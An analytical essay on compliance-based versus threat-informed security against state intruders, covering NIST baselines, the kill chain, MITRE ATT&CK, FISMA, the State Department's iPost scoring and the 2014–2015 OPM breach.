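# Compliance-based and threat-informed security against nation-state attackers

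## Two ways of judging whether a system is secure

Computer security protects information, and the machines that hold it, from people who would read, alter or disable them without permission. An organisation also needs a way to judge whether its protections are good enough. Governments and companies have mostly relied on two methods, often together.

Under compliance-based security, a system counts as secure when the protections on a required list are in place and documented. Auditors can check this from records, interviews and samples. Under threat-informed security, defenders choose protections based on what particular adversaries do or probably will do, then test those protections by attacking them. A red team, a group hired or assigned to act as a real adversary would, tries to get in, and the organisation learns whether its defences stopped, detected or contained the attempt.

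The difference matters most against state intruders, which are intelligence or military services, or groups working for them, that break into computer systems. Government agencies and defence contractors have faced such intruders for decades. The companies that train the most advanced AI models now face them too, because a trained model consists of learned numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. RAND, a US research organisation, grades the protection of weights by the attacker it should withstand, from amateurs to top-priority operations of the most capable states.

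### Controls, baselines and a signature

A control is one required protection. It may be technical, such as multi-factor sign-in (a password plus a second proof of identity, for example a hardware key), or organisational, such as a background check on new staff. The US government draws its controls from SP 800-53, a catalogue maintained by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Its twenty families of controls cover areas such as access rights, audit logs, personnel, buildings and suppliers. In August 2025 NIST finalised release 5.2.0, which added and revised some controls.

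No single system needs the whole catalogue, so NIST also publishes baselines, the minimum sets of controls for systems of a given kind. An agency chooses a baseline by separately rating the harm that would result if outsiders read the information, if somebody corrupted it, and if users could not get at it when they needed it. In FIPS 199, the NIST standard that defines the ratings, low means a limited adverse effect, moderate means a serious one, and high means a severe or catastrophic one. An effect is serious if, for example, the organisation can still perform its primary functions but much less effectively.

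Under NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations*, the highest of the three ratings decides the level of the whole system. A personnel database rated moderate for secrecy, moderate for accuracy and low for availability is a moderate-impact system, so the agency starts from the moderate baseline. It then tailors that baseline by adding, dropping or adjusting controls, and must record its reasons. For example, a small office that cannot divide sensitive duties between two people may instead audit more often or screen its staff more closely.

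Choosing controls is the third of seven steps in *CNSS's Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems (2022)*, the Committee on National Security Systems' companion rulebook for military, intelligence and similar systems. The steps are prepare, categorize, select, implement, assess, authorize and monitor. Assessors check whether the controls are in place and working. A senior official then accepts the remaining risk and signs an authorization to operate, which lets the system run. Afterward, agencies monitor the system, increasingly through frequent automated checks (continuous monitoring) instead of periodic paper reviews.

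This scheme involves a good deal of judgement, despite its reputation for box-ticking. But the impact level measures only how bad a loss would be, not who is trying to cause one. Two moderate-impact systems get the same starting list of controls even if a foreign intelligence service has spent a year targeting one and nobody has ever targeted the other.

NIST says that its baselines do not address insider threats or "advanced persistent threats", the usual term for skilled, well-funded intruders who keep coming back. An organisation that faces either will probably need additional controls. For national security systems, CNSS instead assumes that insider threats exist and that such intruders may already be inside, but its baselines provide only "minimal protection" against them. An agency can therefore implement the high baseline perfectly and still have no reason to think that it could keep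 out a foreign intelligence service. If such a service breaches a compliant system, the fault may lie in the baseline, or with the people who implemented nothing beyond it when NIST had told them to go further.

### How a rule can be worded, and who checks it

Requirements also differ in how much they leave the organisation to decide. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, compares seven US security regimes and sorts their rules by this measure. A prescriptive rule specifies how to protect something, as the detailed procedures for contractors who hold classified information do. An outcome-based rule sets the objective and leaves the means open, as the 18 performance standards in the federal programme for high-risk chemical plants did until the programme's legal authority lapsed in 2023. A risk-informed rule scales the requirement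 to the threats the particular organisation faces. Most of the regimes mixed these types, and NIST's scheme does too, since it has both fixed lists and tailoring.

Their example of the trade-off is a university building that houses dangerous chemicals. A rule requiring a perimeter fence makes little sense on an open campus, where locks and access checks on that building would do more. But a fence is easy to verify. Whether a facility's own plan achieves "adequate" security is a matter of opinion, and someone competent has to read every plan. Smaller health-care providers, which have to assess their own risks under US privacy law, reported trouble doing so at all.

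Which model of security is in use depends at least as much on how someone checks the system as on how the rule is worded. A prescriptive rule can require a yearly attack by a red team, and an organisation can meet an outcome-based rule with a well-written document that nobody tests. The US Defense Department at first let contractors attest to their own compliance with its security rules. Mitch and colleagues recount that auditors who examined a sample in 2019 found that contractors were not consistently implementing required controls, including multi-factor sign-in. A breach at such a firm would be better evidence against self-attestation than against the required controls, since the firm had not followed them.

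### What a state can do that most criminals cannot

Most criminals want money quickly, so if one company is hard to break into, they try another. An intelligence service usually wants something that only one or a few organisations have, so it cannot switch to an easier target, and it can wait. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011) describes campaigns that ran for several years against a single set of targets.

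A top-tier intelligence service can also recruit insiders, such as an administrator who already has a valid account, a badge and a reason to be there. It can compromise a supplier so that the target installs the intruder's code during an ordinary update or delivery. It can find or buy zero-days, which are software flaws that intruders exploit before the maker has a fix. And it can send officers to copy a disk in a hotel room or attach a device to a machine that has no internet connection.

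Criminals have adopted some of these means. Gangs bribe employees, and the richer ones buy zero-days. But they can seldom use all of these means against one target for years, with the backing of a government that will not arrest them. States do not always use their best tools, because a simple deceptive email often works. But the other means are available to them, and ordinary protections do not block them. Strom, Battaglia and colleagues (2017) conceded in *Finding Cyber Threats with ATT&CK-Based Analytics* that defenders had no fully effective way to prevent the exploitation of every zero-day and no cost-effective way to secure supply chains. They also cited an estimate by the security company FireEye that in 2015 the median organisation took 146 days to discover a compromise.

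### The kill chain

Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin worked at Lockheed Martin, the US defence contractor, and wrote from the experience of its incident response team. They complained that conventional defence dealt only with flaws. Defenders installed the makers' fixes for known flaws, ran anti-virus software, and began to investigate once an intruder was already in. They made little use of the fact that the same intruders kept returning.

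The paper by Hutchins and colleagues borrows a military term, the kill chain, for a sequence of steps that fails if any step fails. The intruder studies the target (reconnaissance), joins an exploit to a remote-control program in one file (weaponization), gets the file to the victim (delivery), triggers the flaw (exploitation), plants a backdoor (installation) and opens a channel to an outside server (command and control). The theft or sabotage comes last, in a phase called actions on objectives. Defenders draw up a table with these seven phases down the side and six possible responses across the top: detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive and destroy. In the exploitation row, for example, monitoring software on the machine detects the attack and a patch denies it. Empty cells are candidates for the next investment. Many of the entries are ordinary protections, such as firewalls, audit logs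 and patches, and a compliance officer would recognise nearly all of them. Organisations following either model therefore adopt many of the same protections, though for different reasons.

In Lockheed's own case, on 3 March 2009, five people received an email about an aerospace conference with a PDF attached. The PDF exploited a flaw in Adobe's software that Adobe had acknowledged in February but did not patch until 10 March. A second email came the next day, with a new subject but the same exploit and backdoor. The third, on 23 March, had a new sender, new recipients, a subject line about celebrities without makeup, and a PowerPoint file that exploited a previously unknown flaw, which Microsoft patched only on 12 May. But the sender had connected through the same internet address as on 4 March, and the installer and backdoor were identical to the earlier ones. The defenders, who had analysed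 the first two emails, blocked the third.

No patch existed for any of the three attacks when they arrived, so even a network with a perfect patching score would have been open to all of them.

This is a single case, chosen by the defenders who won it, and their success depended on the intruder reusing tools. The paper argues that reuse is almost unavoidable because building new tools each time costs too much. That is plausible for an intruder with hundreds of targets, but an intelligence service that badly wants one thing from one company may find the expense reasonable. A recruited employee or a supplier's compromised update would also get past most defences against suspicious email. The paper concludes that such aggressors have "no inherent advantage over defenders", but three emails are limited evidence for such a general claim.

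### ATT&CK and the experiments at Fort Meade

Attackers can easily change an internet address or a malicious file, but their habits inside a network are harder to change. Researchers at MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, built their approach on these habits. They started by assuming breach, which means designing defences on the premise that an intruder is already inside.

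From 2010, MITRE ran the Fort Meade eXperiment, or FMX (Computer Weekly, 2022), on part of its live corporate network. About 250 machines had sensors on them, and staff went on with their normal work. Every few months a red team broke in, and a blue team of defenders tried to find it and trace what it had done. The experiment needed real users because, as Strom and colleagues explain, defenders in an empty laboratory might have set their alarms to go off at actions that system administrators perform every day.

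In 2013 the observers noticed that the red team was not behaving like real intruders. According to ATT&CK project leader Adam Pennington, in Help Net Security's *MITRE ATT&CK project leader on why the framework remains vital*, they wanted the team to change its methods but had no common vocabulary for asking. They turned to data on actual attacks and ended up with a spreadsheet, which grew into ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of techniques that real intruders have used. *MITRE ATT&CK: Design and Philosophy* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) dates the first version to September 2013 and the public release, with 96 techniques, to May 2015.

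The catalogue groups intruders' techniques by tactic, meaning the immediate purpose they serve, such as keeping a foothold or moving to another machine. One technique uses the Windows task scheduler to run a program on a remote computer. Administrators also do this legitimately, so a single instance doesn't prove an intrusion. But if someone copied an unfamiliar file to that computer just before, and the file then opens a connection to the outside, the sequence is suspicious regardless of which malware is used. Defenders can rehearse such sequences and measure how many they catch.

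ATT&CK's coverage of state intruders is incomplete. MITRE draws mainly on public reports, and Strom and colleagues acknowledge in their design paper that most discovered incidents never become public. The catalogue also lacks operations that nobody discovered, which presumably include the best ones. Strom and colleagues also warn against using it as a checklist. An alarm on one Windows command that displays network settings looks like coverage of that technique, but an intruder can get the same details through another command. A security team that works through the ATT&CK chart just to mark every technique as covered is practising another form of compliance.

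### Two hundred open accounts

Suppose a rule requires multi-factor sign-in on all 10,000 accounts in an organisation, and the organisation enforces it on 98% of them. An auditor may well score that as nearly complete, but an intruder needs only one of the 200 accounts that still open with a password alone.

If the open accounts are scattered at random and an intruder has stolen *n* passwords, the chance that at least one works is about 1 − 0.98ⁿ. That is 18% for ten stolen passwords, about 50% for thirty-five and 87% for a hundred. In practice, the open accounts are seldom random. They tend to be old accounts, shared accounts and accounts that programs use, and some of those have broad privileges.

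The 98% coverage is still useful. Every stolen password would work without the control, but a criminal with three of them now has about a 6% chance of getting in. A red team might get in through one open account and report it, which proves that a way in exists but doesn't show how many others there are. Finding the other 199 would take an inventory. The percentage doesn't measure what an intruder could reach through each open account, or whether anyone would notice the intruder using it.

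To judge the two models on a real breach, an analyst therefore needs to know what the rules required, whether the victim had passed its audit, what had been tested, whether the testers read documents, scanned machines or attacked them, and what the intruder did. The analyst must also ask whether the other model would have done better with the knowledge and money available at the time. That question is the hardest to answer fairly, because the intrusions that a well-maintained baseline prevented leave no case to study.

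## The 2002 federal security law and the State Department's alternative

The Federal Information Security Management Act (FISMA), which became US law in December 2002, gave every federal agency the same set of duties for protecting its computer systems. Its principal author was Tom Davis, a Republican congressman from Virginia. Within four years of the law's passage, critics were saying that it produced paperwork rather than security. Congress revised it in 2014.

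*Information Security* (2006), a report to Congress by its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), described the law's requirements. Each agency had to assess its risks, write policies in proportion to them, train its staff, prepare for incidents and outages, and keep an inventory of its major systems. It had to test the controls on each of those systems at least once a year and fix any weaknesses it found. The requirements also covered contractors' systems that handled an agency's information. The agency's inspector general, an independent auditor inside the agency, evaluated the programme annually. NIST wrote the standards, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, approved or rejected each agency's programme and reported to Congress.

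### From category to signature

Agencies did much of this work through a procedure called certification and accreditation. For a system that books visa interviews, for example, a department's staff would first set the impact level, then write a security plan describing the system and the controls that protect it. Assessors would then check the management, operational and technical controls in the plan, a technical evaluation known as certification.

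The assessors nearly always find weaknesses. The department records each one in a "plan of action and milestones", with the resources needed and a date for the repair. A senior official then reads the file and signs the authorization to operate, known at the time as accreditation. Every quarter the department tells OMB how many repairs are finished, late or new, and after about three years it repeats the whole process.

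An accredited system could therefore have many known weaknesses, as long as someone had listed them and a senior official had accepted them. This is reasonable, since no system is free of flaws and a named official should answer for the ones that remain. But it means the share of systems that are accredited is a poor measure of how hard they are to break into.

Agencies reported that 62% of their systems had been through the procedure in 2003, 77% in 2004 and 85% in 2005. But GAO pointed out that from 2004 to 2005, the share of systems whose controls the agency had tested fell from 76% to 72%, and the share it had reviewed in the past year fell from 96% to 84%. Only 61% of systems had a tested plan for continuing to operate after a failure, and the rate was lowest for high-impact systems. Eight inspectors general rated their own agency's certification process "poor", and only 13 of 24 considered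 the inventory of systems substantially complete.

So officials were signing for more systems while testing a smaller share of them.

### The report cards

The House Government Reform Committee, which Davis chaired, turned the agencies' annual reports into letter grades. Its *Sixth Report Card on Computer Security at Federal Departments and Agencies* (2006) gave the government as a whole a D+ for 2005. Prince's *Uncle Sam Gets a C-Minus for Information Security* (2007) lists the overall grades from 2003 to 2006 as D, D+, D+ and C-, which average about a D+.

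Davis was especially unhappy with the departments of Defense, Homeland Security, Justice and State, whose scores, he told a hearing, "remained unacceptably low or dropped precipitously". Nextgov's *D+ for fed security -- again* (2006) reports that Homeland Security got an F for the second year running. Those four departments would presumably be among a foreign intelligence service's top targets. In 2006 intruders broke into unclassified networks at the State and Commerce Departments, and critics who complained about the law's paperwork had such intrusions in mind.

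The grades are weaker evidence than they look because the committee based them on what agencies reported about themselves. A grade could reflect an agency's record-keeping, such as a missing inventory, as well as the security of its network. Bruce Brody, who had held senior technology posts at the Departments of Energy and Veterans Affairs, thought the grades had little to do with security. The law "quickly devolved into a paperwork compliance exercise", he told Chickowski in *2 minutes on … Is FISMA effective?* Brody wanted chief information officers to manage the security of all their agency's systems centrally, with automated tools. Doug Landoll, a security executive quoted in the same article, replied that the grades made people answerable for the first time, which brought bigger budgets and more training.

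GAO's auditors did examine systems, and *Information Security* (2005) reported "pervasive weaknesses" in the policies and practices of all 24 major agencies. According to the 2006 testimony, most of them had faults in access control, which determines who may read or change information. In reports on their own financial systems, six agencies classed information security as a material weakness, the most serious audit category, and 14 classed it one step lower.

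### Interior's certified systems

A lawsuit provided the best early evidence that a certificate could be worth little. Native American beneficiaries of trust accounts managed by the Department of the Interior sued the department for failing to protect their data. The suit alleged breach of trust, not a violation of FISMA, but the judge used FISMA's requirements to assess the department's security. In the law-review article *Rethinking FISMA and Federal Information Security Policy*, Silvers (2006) found no other federal case that had examined an agency's compliance with the law.

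Interior had told OMB in 2004 that 83% of its systems had effective security and privacy controls. The court heard that administrators at the department's Bureau of Land Management made no effort to block the source of repeated test attacks. At another Interior office, nobody had looked at the intrusion alarms for about 45 days, and one system had been on the internet for 26 days without any alarms. The court also found numerous weaknesses in systems that Interior had certified.

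This evidence comes from one department, which plaintiffs had chosen because they thought its security was bad. Still, as Silvers says, it casts doubt on the self-reporting on which the whole scheme relied. Within weeks, a hired attacker and a contractor looking at logs found problems that the certificates had not revealed.

Silvers attributed the problem to the structure of the law. The law gave agencies no new money, so security work competed with everything else in the budget. The public took no interest, and members of Congress had little to gain from pressing the matter. OMB could punish an agency by cutting its technology budget, which would make its security worse, or by bringing in an outside manager to do the work, which an overworked agency might welcome. Nearly every major agency was behind, so OMB could hardly punish them all. At least four senior people in each agency shared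 responsibility, so it was hard to know whom to blame.

The law also left unclear who was responsible for some outside systems. State Department staff bought supplies with Citibank purchase cards and tracked the spending in a Citibank database. The law did not make clear whether the department had to ensure that the database met federal rules, or whether that duty fell to the General Services Administration, which had negotiated the contract for the whole government. GAO's report on the subject assigned the duty to both agencies on the same page. Officials who wanted to comply had nobody to ask. Silvers proposed a security "czar" inside OMB to settle such questions, along with surprise inspections and extra money for agencies that did well.

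### Fifty feet of shelves

At an October 2009 hearing, published as the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *More Security, Less Waste* (2010), Senator Thomas Carper of Delaware said in his opening statement that certification and accreditation paperwork cost about $1.3 billion a year across the government. He complained that OMB had never tracked what agencies spent on security as a whole or whether the spending worked.

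John Streufert, the State Department's chief information security officer, brought the security reports for a single system, about 2,000 pages in binders, when he testified. He said the department had spent $133 million over six years on such reports for its 150 major systems. They came to 95,000 pages, at roughly $1,400 a page, and took up 50 feet of shelf. He called the security plans, contingency plans and test results in them "all important things to do" and warned against throwing out the paper before something stronger was in place. The reports were very accurate, but they were out of date within days.

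The department later compared two full scans of its network, taken 15 days apart, and found 150 to 200 significant software changes a week. At the lower rate, that is more than 23,000 changes between one three-year review and the next.

### Who made it a paper exercise?

Defenders of FISMA reasonably reply that the law required agencies to protect information in proportion to the risk and to test their controls at least once a year, and that the three-year cycle came from federal regulation, not the statute. Carper himself said that agencies could copy the State Department's newer methods without new legislation. Davis told the same hearing that the law was meant to get agencies to master the basics first. Davis thought it needed red-team attacks and measures such as the time between a break-in and its discovery.

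Each year OMB asked agencies mostly whether their controls were in place. Gregory Wilshusen of GAO testified that agencies knew how to measure how well their controls worked and sometimes did, but that they mainly collected compliance figures because OMB asked for those. Vivek Kundra, the federal chief information officer, who had taken over this work at OMB in 2009, largely agreed. He said OMB should ask how long an agency took to install patches instead of whether it had a programme for installing them. Until 2009, agencies had e-mailed their answers on hundreds of spreadsheets, which kept three people busy full time.

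OMB responded to criticism, though slowly. In *Information Security* (2005), GAO recommended that OMB collect figures by level of risk, and OMB did so in the next round. GAO also wanted inspectors general to report on the quality of more of the agencies' work, such as their annual system reviews, but OMB's instructions did not cover that until fiscal 2009.

The other part of the defence of compliance-based security rests on GAO's audits, which found that none of the 24 major agencies had fully carried out the security programme the law required. Many had not properly assessed their risks or checked that staff followed existing policies, and 14 had rules for configuring their machines securely but did not always apply them. On this view, the agencies failed at compliance-based security because they hardly practised it. If intruders got into a network that an agency had never fully inventoried,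 the requirement to keep an inventory was not at fault.

Much of this is right, so the record of those years cannot show how a fully compliant agency would have fared against a foreign intelligence service. But it understates Congress's responsibility. All 24 agencies failed to finish what the law required, and the law provided no funding, so its design is at least partly to blame. Congress also wanted a report every year, and a count of signed files is about the easiest thing to include. Davis's own committee then graded the reports. Carper concluded that there was "blame enough to go around for all", which seems fair.

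### How iPost worked

The State Department received four Fs and a D- in the first five years of grades, which gave it a strong motive to try something else. Streufert had already tried scanning and scoring at the US Agency for International Development, where, according to the State Department, the approach removed two-thirds of the measured risk in six months. At State, he and his colleagues built a larger version into an application called iPost.

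The programme covered the Windows computers on OpenNet, the department's worldwide unclassified network. A scanner probed each machine for known flaws and unsafe settings. Microsoft management software on the machine reported missing patches and old anti-virus files, and the department's directory of accounts showed the age of every password. Streufert testified that the department checked eight factors at least every 36 hours and configurations twice a month. GAO examined the programme in *Information Security* (2011) and found the following scoring rules, under which a higher score meant more risk.

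| What iPost scored | Points, as of August 2010 |
|---|---|
| Known flaws | From 0.01 or 0.1 for the mildest to 10 for the worst |
| Missing patches | 3, 6, 9 or 10 each, by severity |
| Unsafe settings | Mostly less than 1 each (State's documents disagreed) |
| Old anti-virus file | 6 a day after six days' grace |
| Standard software missing or in an unapproved version | 5 each |
| User password older than 60 days | 1 a day |
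| Computer account password older than 35 days | 1 a day |
| Management software not reporting properly | 100, plus 10 a day |
| No scan for flaws in 15 days | 5, plus 1 for each further week |
| No scan of settings in 30 days | 5, plus 1 for each further 15 days |

The points for known flaws started from a public severity scale that runs from 0 to 10. Simple addition would have made two flaws of severity 4 as urgent as one of severity 8, although the single flaw is far more dangerous. The department therefore cubed each severity and divided by 100:

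points = severity³ ÷ 100

A flaw of severity 10 still scored 10, but one of severity 8 scored 5.12 and one of severity 4 scored 0.64. An administrator now had to fix eight flaws of severity 4 to gain as much as from fixing one of severity 8.

For each embassy or office, iPost divided the total points by the number of machines, so that small and large posts could compete fairly, and converted the average into a letter grade. At first, an average of up to 40 points, equivalent to four of the worst possible flaws on every computer, earned an A+. State admitted that this was "hardly laudable" but argued that if everyone had begun with a D or an F, nobody would have tried. In early 2010, when too many offices had As and Bs, State began to make each grade three times harder to earn.

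The department also adjusted the scoring to make it fairer. Embassies were losing points for an outdated version of Java that came with software from headquarters, and they could not fix it themselves. In March 2009 the department moved those points to the headquarters executive responsible for the software until there was an update.

Between July 2008 and July 2009, measured risk dropped by 89% at domestic offices and 90% abroad, and by July 2010 the department put the overall drop at 93%. Of the 40 officials who answered GAO's survey, which was not a representative sample, 31 looked at iPost at least weekly. One told the auditors that checking it was his first task of the morning.

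### What GAO found

GAO agreed that iPost helped staff find and fix weaknesses faster, but it objected to treating the score as a measure of the department's risk.

The programme covered only Windows machines on OpenNet, leaving out about 5,000 routers and switches, as well as the firewalls, databases and mainframes. An intruder who controls a router can watch or redirect the traffic even of machines with perfect scores. The ten components were those with readily available data, so physical security, staff vetting and planning for outages did not count. State could not show how far its working groups had considered threats, their likelihood or their consequences when setting the points, and officials conceded that these had not been fully considered. State also had not adjusted scores from the public severity scale to its own circumstances, as the scale allows, so the same flaw counted equally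 on an ambassador's computer and on a spare machine in the mail room.

The scanning was also less complete than scheduled. GAO checked 120 weekly scans at 15 sites in the summer of 2010. Only 7% reached every Windows machine at the site, and 28% reached fewer than 40% of them. The number of computers on the network ranged from about 84,000 to 121,000 in different iPost reports. Missed scans could even improve a machine's score. If a machine with 40 points of known flaws went unscanned for long enough, iPost deleted the old findings and assigned points only for the missing scans. That penalty started at 5 points and would have taken about 35 more weeks to reach 40.

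GAO also warned that a site's score could fall without any fixes, because the department had curved the results or moved points to another office. Moving points doesn't change the department's overall score, so it can't account for much of the 89% fall. Most of the fall probably came from thousands of administrators installing patches and changing settings.

State accepted two of GAO's seven recommendations in full and two in part, and rejected three. The department replied that covering every area of security was "impossible and impracticable", and that federal policy required only security in proportion to risk. It saw little value in writing more documents about a network that changed every week. GAO answered that it had never asked for complete coverage. It wanted the results in the official security plan, partly because State had excused some weaknesses for a year or more without any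 plan for fixing them. Someone with authority should have known about those weaknesses and accepted them, and the signature in the old procedure was meant to ensure this.

### Would a lower score keep out an intelligence service?

The department told GAO that it was using iPost to replace "the compliance-based security regime" with continuous monitoring, so that it could deal with advanced, persistent attackers. Yet nearly every item in the table checks for a required condition, such as a patch or a password under 60 days old. iPost was still compliance-based security, done every few days instead of every three years by people who could see the results and had a reason to care about them. That was a big improvement, but it didn't make the defences specific to any adversary.

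State's response to one attack was a partial exception. In January 2010 Google announced that intruders, whom it traced to China, had broken into its network. They turned out to have used a flaw in Internet Explorer, which State had to patch on 94,200 workstations in 24 time zones. State set aside its usual ten-point scale and created a "special threat designation" for the flaw, so news of an actual campaign changed what administrators did first. But the intruders had used the flaw before Microsoft had a patch, and until then a State Department computer with the same flaw would have received no points for it.

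The best argument for the score is that many break-ins rely on known flaws. State hired testers to attack its own systems, and Streufert told the Senate that 80% of their successful attacks exploited flaws already listed in NIST's public database. Once inside, the testers used known flaws and weak settings to move from machine to machine. Fixing those flaws removes an intruder's easiest options but doesn't stop the other 20% of attacks. Hired testers also seldom have zero-days to use or years to wait.

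As with the 200 open accounts, an average doesn't show how little an intruder needs. If machines on a network start with an average of four serious known flaws each, scattered at random, and administrators remove 90% of the flaws, the average falls to 0.4 and the chance that a given machine has at least one falls from about 98% to 33%. This helps against an intruder who tries one machine and moves on, but one who can try ten machines again has a 98% chance of finding a flaw. Criminals may well give up before then, but an intelligence service that wants the State Department's cables can't get them by switching to an easier target.

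The score also did not cover intruders who were already inside, and patching the flaw they had used would not remove them. Carper asked Streufert how continuous monitoring would deal with a back door left behind after an earlier break-in. Streufert praised penetration tests and described how known flaws let attackers in and help them spread. He did not explain how iPost would find the back door, and none of its ten components looked for one.

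State recorded 2,104 attacks in 2008 and more than 3,000 in the first half of 2010, while its risk score was falling by 90 percent. These counts don't show whether the network became more secure, because attackers may have become busier or staff better at reporting. A better test would have been to send the same red team against the network in July 2008 and again in July 2009, and to compare how far it got and how long the defenders took to notice. State's reply to GAO contains no such comparison.

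## The breach at the Office of Personnel Management and the revised law

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) is the US government's human resources agency, and in 2014 it also managed background investigations for most federal security clearances. The investigation files record applicants' mental health treatment, drug use and money troubles. In 2014 and 2015, intruders copied investigation files on about 21.5 million people, along with 4.2 million personnel records and the fingerprints of 5.6 million people.

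The Associated Press article *Missed opportunities detailed ahead of personnel agency hack* (2016) reports that the US government suspected Chinese espionage. After a year-long investigation, Republican staff of the House Oversight Committee linked the thefts to Axiom and Deep Panda, two groups that security companies have tied to China. The committee's chairman, Jason Chaffetz, said only that the attack came from overseas.

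An intelligence service could use the files to look for CIA officers posing as diplomats. The CIA did its own background checks, so these officers would appear on a list of embassy staff but not in OPM's records. Krebs on Security (2016) cites a Washington Post report that the CIA withdrew a number of officers from Beijing for this reason.

### Two intruders, one expulsion

The House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016) dates the earliest known access to July 2012, based on malware that OPM found only in 2015. It is unclear how those intruders got in. OPM kept so few logs that nobody is likely to learn what they took during the first 17 months.

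On 20 March 2014 the government's computer emergency team told OPM that data was leaving its network. OPM and the team decided to watch the intruder for a while to learn what they could. While they watched, the intruder copied manuals and other documents about the systems that held the background files. A witness told the committee that the documents might have included account names and the names and addresses of important machines.

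On 7 May a second intruder signed in with credentials from KeyPoint, a background-investigation contractor, and installed a back door. OPM was busy with the first intruder and did not notice the second. When it saw the first intruder install keyloggers on several database administrators' workstations, it decided to wait no longer. On 27 May it carried out an expulsion plan called the "Big Bang", which removed the first intruder but not the second.

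In June the second intruder took remote control of sessions on sensitive servers and probably reached the mainframe. The intruder took the background files from the network in July and August. By December the intruder had moved from OPM's network into an Interior Department data centre, which held the personnel records, and copied those too. The intruder took the fingerprint data on about 26 March 2015.

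OPM's security staff found the intrusion on 15 April 2015, when they noticed an unfamiliar encryption certificate in traffic to opmsecurity.org. Someone had registered the site a year earlier under the name Steve Rogers, Captain America's real name. Brendan Saulsbury, a contract engineer, told the House Oversight Committee (2016) that the malware was disguised as part of McAfee's anti-virus software. OPM did not use McAfee, so he was certain that the file was malicious.

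By then 343 days had passed since the KeyPoint sign-in, more than twice the 146 days that FireEye estimated as the median for 2015.

### What the inspector general had reported

OPM's inspector general audited the agency's security every year, as the 2002 law required. The 2014 audit ran from April to September at OPM's headquarters in Washington. During that time, the second intruder signed in, explored the network and took the background files, but the auditors' task was to check controls, not to look for intruders.

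The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Management Act Audit* (2014), published on 12 November, found that 11 of OPM's 47 major systems were running without a valid authorization to operate. Two of these hosted over 65% of the systems that OPM ran itself, and two others belonged to the office responsible for background investigations. Michael Esser, the assistant inspector general in charge of the audits, acknowledged in a footnote to *Statement of Michael R. Esser* (2015) that the inspector general's own office co-owned another.

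The auditors advised OPM's director, Katherine Archuleta, to consider shutting down systems without a valid authorization, but OPM shut down none of them. Archuleta later explained in testimony that federal workers and retirees depended on some of the systems for their pay and benefits (*Lawmakers worry US OPM breaches endanger national security*).

The advice came too late to protect the background files, which intruders had taken in the summer. Following it at once might have disrupted the December theft, but Esser did not link any of the eleven systems to the intrusion. The lapses were also recent. Auditors had been unhappy with OPM's authorizations in 2010, saw them improve, and dropped the subject from their list of concerns in fiscal 2012, the year of the first known access. The eleven authorizations lapsed because the systems' owners missed the three-year renewals due in fiscal 2014.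 Most of the systems presumably had valid authorizations while intruders were already inside the network.

In a later audit, quoted in FedScoop's *Audit*, the inspector general conceded that a system without a valid authorization is not necessarily insecure but is much more likely to have unidentified flaws. By then OPM had fallen further behind. In April 2015 its chief information officer issued a memo extending every expired authorization, according to an audit excerpt posted by beSpacific. The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit* for fiscal 2015 counted up to 23 major systems without a valid authorization.

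### Which controls would have mattered?

Multi-factor sign-in was the missing control most likely to have made a difference. OMB had told agencies to require smart cards on all federal systems by the start of fiscal 2012, 31 months before the intruder used KeyPoint's credentials. None of OPM's 47 major applications required one. If OPM had enforced the rule for everyone, the intruder could not have logged in on 7 May with only a stolen user name and password.

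The sources disagree about sign-in to the network itself. The auditors reported that by the end of September 2014 over 95% of workstations required a card, and that remote users needed a card and a password. Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016) reported that House investigators found 99% of users needed only a password. The two figures may be for different months, or one may be a share of workstations and the other a share of users. The auditors also wrote that they had not had time to verify the reliability of data from OPM's computers. Even 95% coverage would have left attackers some workstations that didn't require a card.

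The House staff overstated the case when they concluded that two-factor sign-in for remote users, which OPM adopted in early 2015, would have "precluded continued access by the intruder". The rule would have blocked further use of the stolen credentials, but a back door connects to the intruder's server by itself and needs no password. The intruder took the fingerprint data in late March 2015, when the new rule may already have been in force. The rule would have helped most if OPM had adopted it before 7 May 2014.

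A detection tool from Cylance would probably have helped too. Ordinary anti-virus software compares files with a list of known malware, but this tool examined each file's structure, so it could recognise uncatalogued malware. It identified the attackers' malware in April 2015. OPM's director of security operations had recommended deploying it after the March 2014 warning, but the agency's leaders allegedly ignored him, according to SecurityWeek. If they had agreed, OPM would have had a fair chance of finding the second back door before the attackers took the files. But an agency could satisfy a general requirement for anti-virus protection without such a tool.

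The other gaps probably mattered less, or mattered only in combination.

| Control | State at OPM in 2014 | Probable effect on the second intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Central analysis of security logs | Covered about 80% of major systems; false alarms caused a backlog | Might have exposed the movement between servers in June, if analysts had time to look |
| Traffic logs for the background-investigation system | Began in March 2014 | Could have shown what left, but not stopped it |
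| Inventory of servers and databases | Incomplete | None by itself, but a search for back doors depends on it |
| Scans and patches | Some servers never scanned, many patched late | None at entry, since the intruder had valid credentials; possibly some afterwards |
| Encryption of stored files | Difficult or impossible on some systems 25 to 30 years old, according to OPM | Little, once the intruder had an administrator's access |
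| Yearly test of each system's controls | Adequate for 37 of 47 systems | Would have documented the gaps again |
| Timely repair of known weaknesses | 38 of 47 systems had repairs over 120 days late | Depends on the repair |

### Did compliance fail, or did OPM fail to comply?

The House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), written by the Republican staff, concluded that the breach was preventable and that OPM's leaders had ignored repeated warnings from the inspector general. The staff called the breach "a failure of culture and leadership, not technology".

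The House Oversight Democrats refused to endorse the report and replied with *Cummings Releases Staff Memo on Cyber Attacks Against OPM* (2016). They said a sophisticated adversary had run a planned campaign against both OPM and its contractors, and that the government's security requirements for contractors were inadequate. They also said that no intelligence agency had noticed the intruders, and that OPM had caught them itself with new tools deployed by its chief information officer, Donna Seymour. They thought the Republicans had treated her unfairly.

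Both sides are partly right, and their positions conflict less than the press releases suggest. The new tools did find the intruder, but OPM should have installed them a year earlier. The intruder did get in with the contractor's credentials, but OPM decided what those credentials gave access to.

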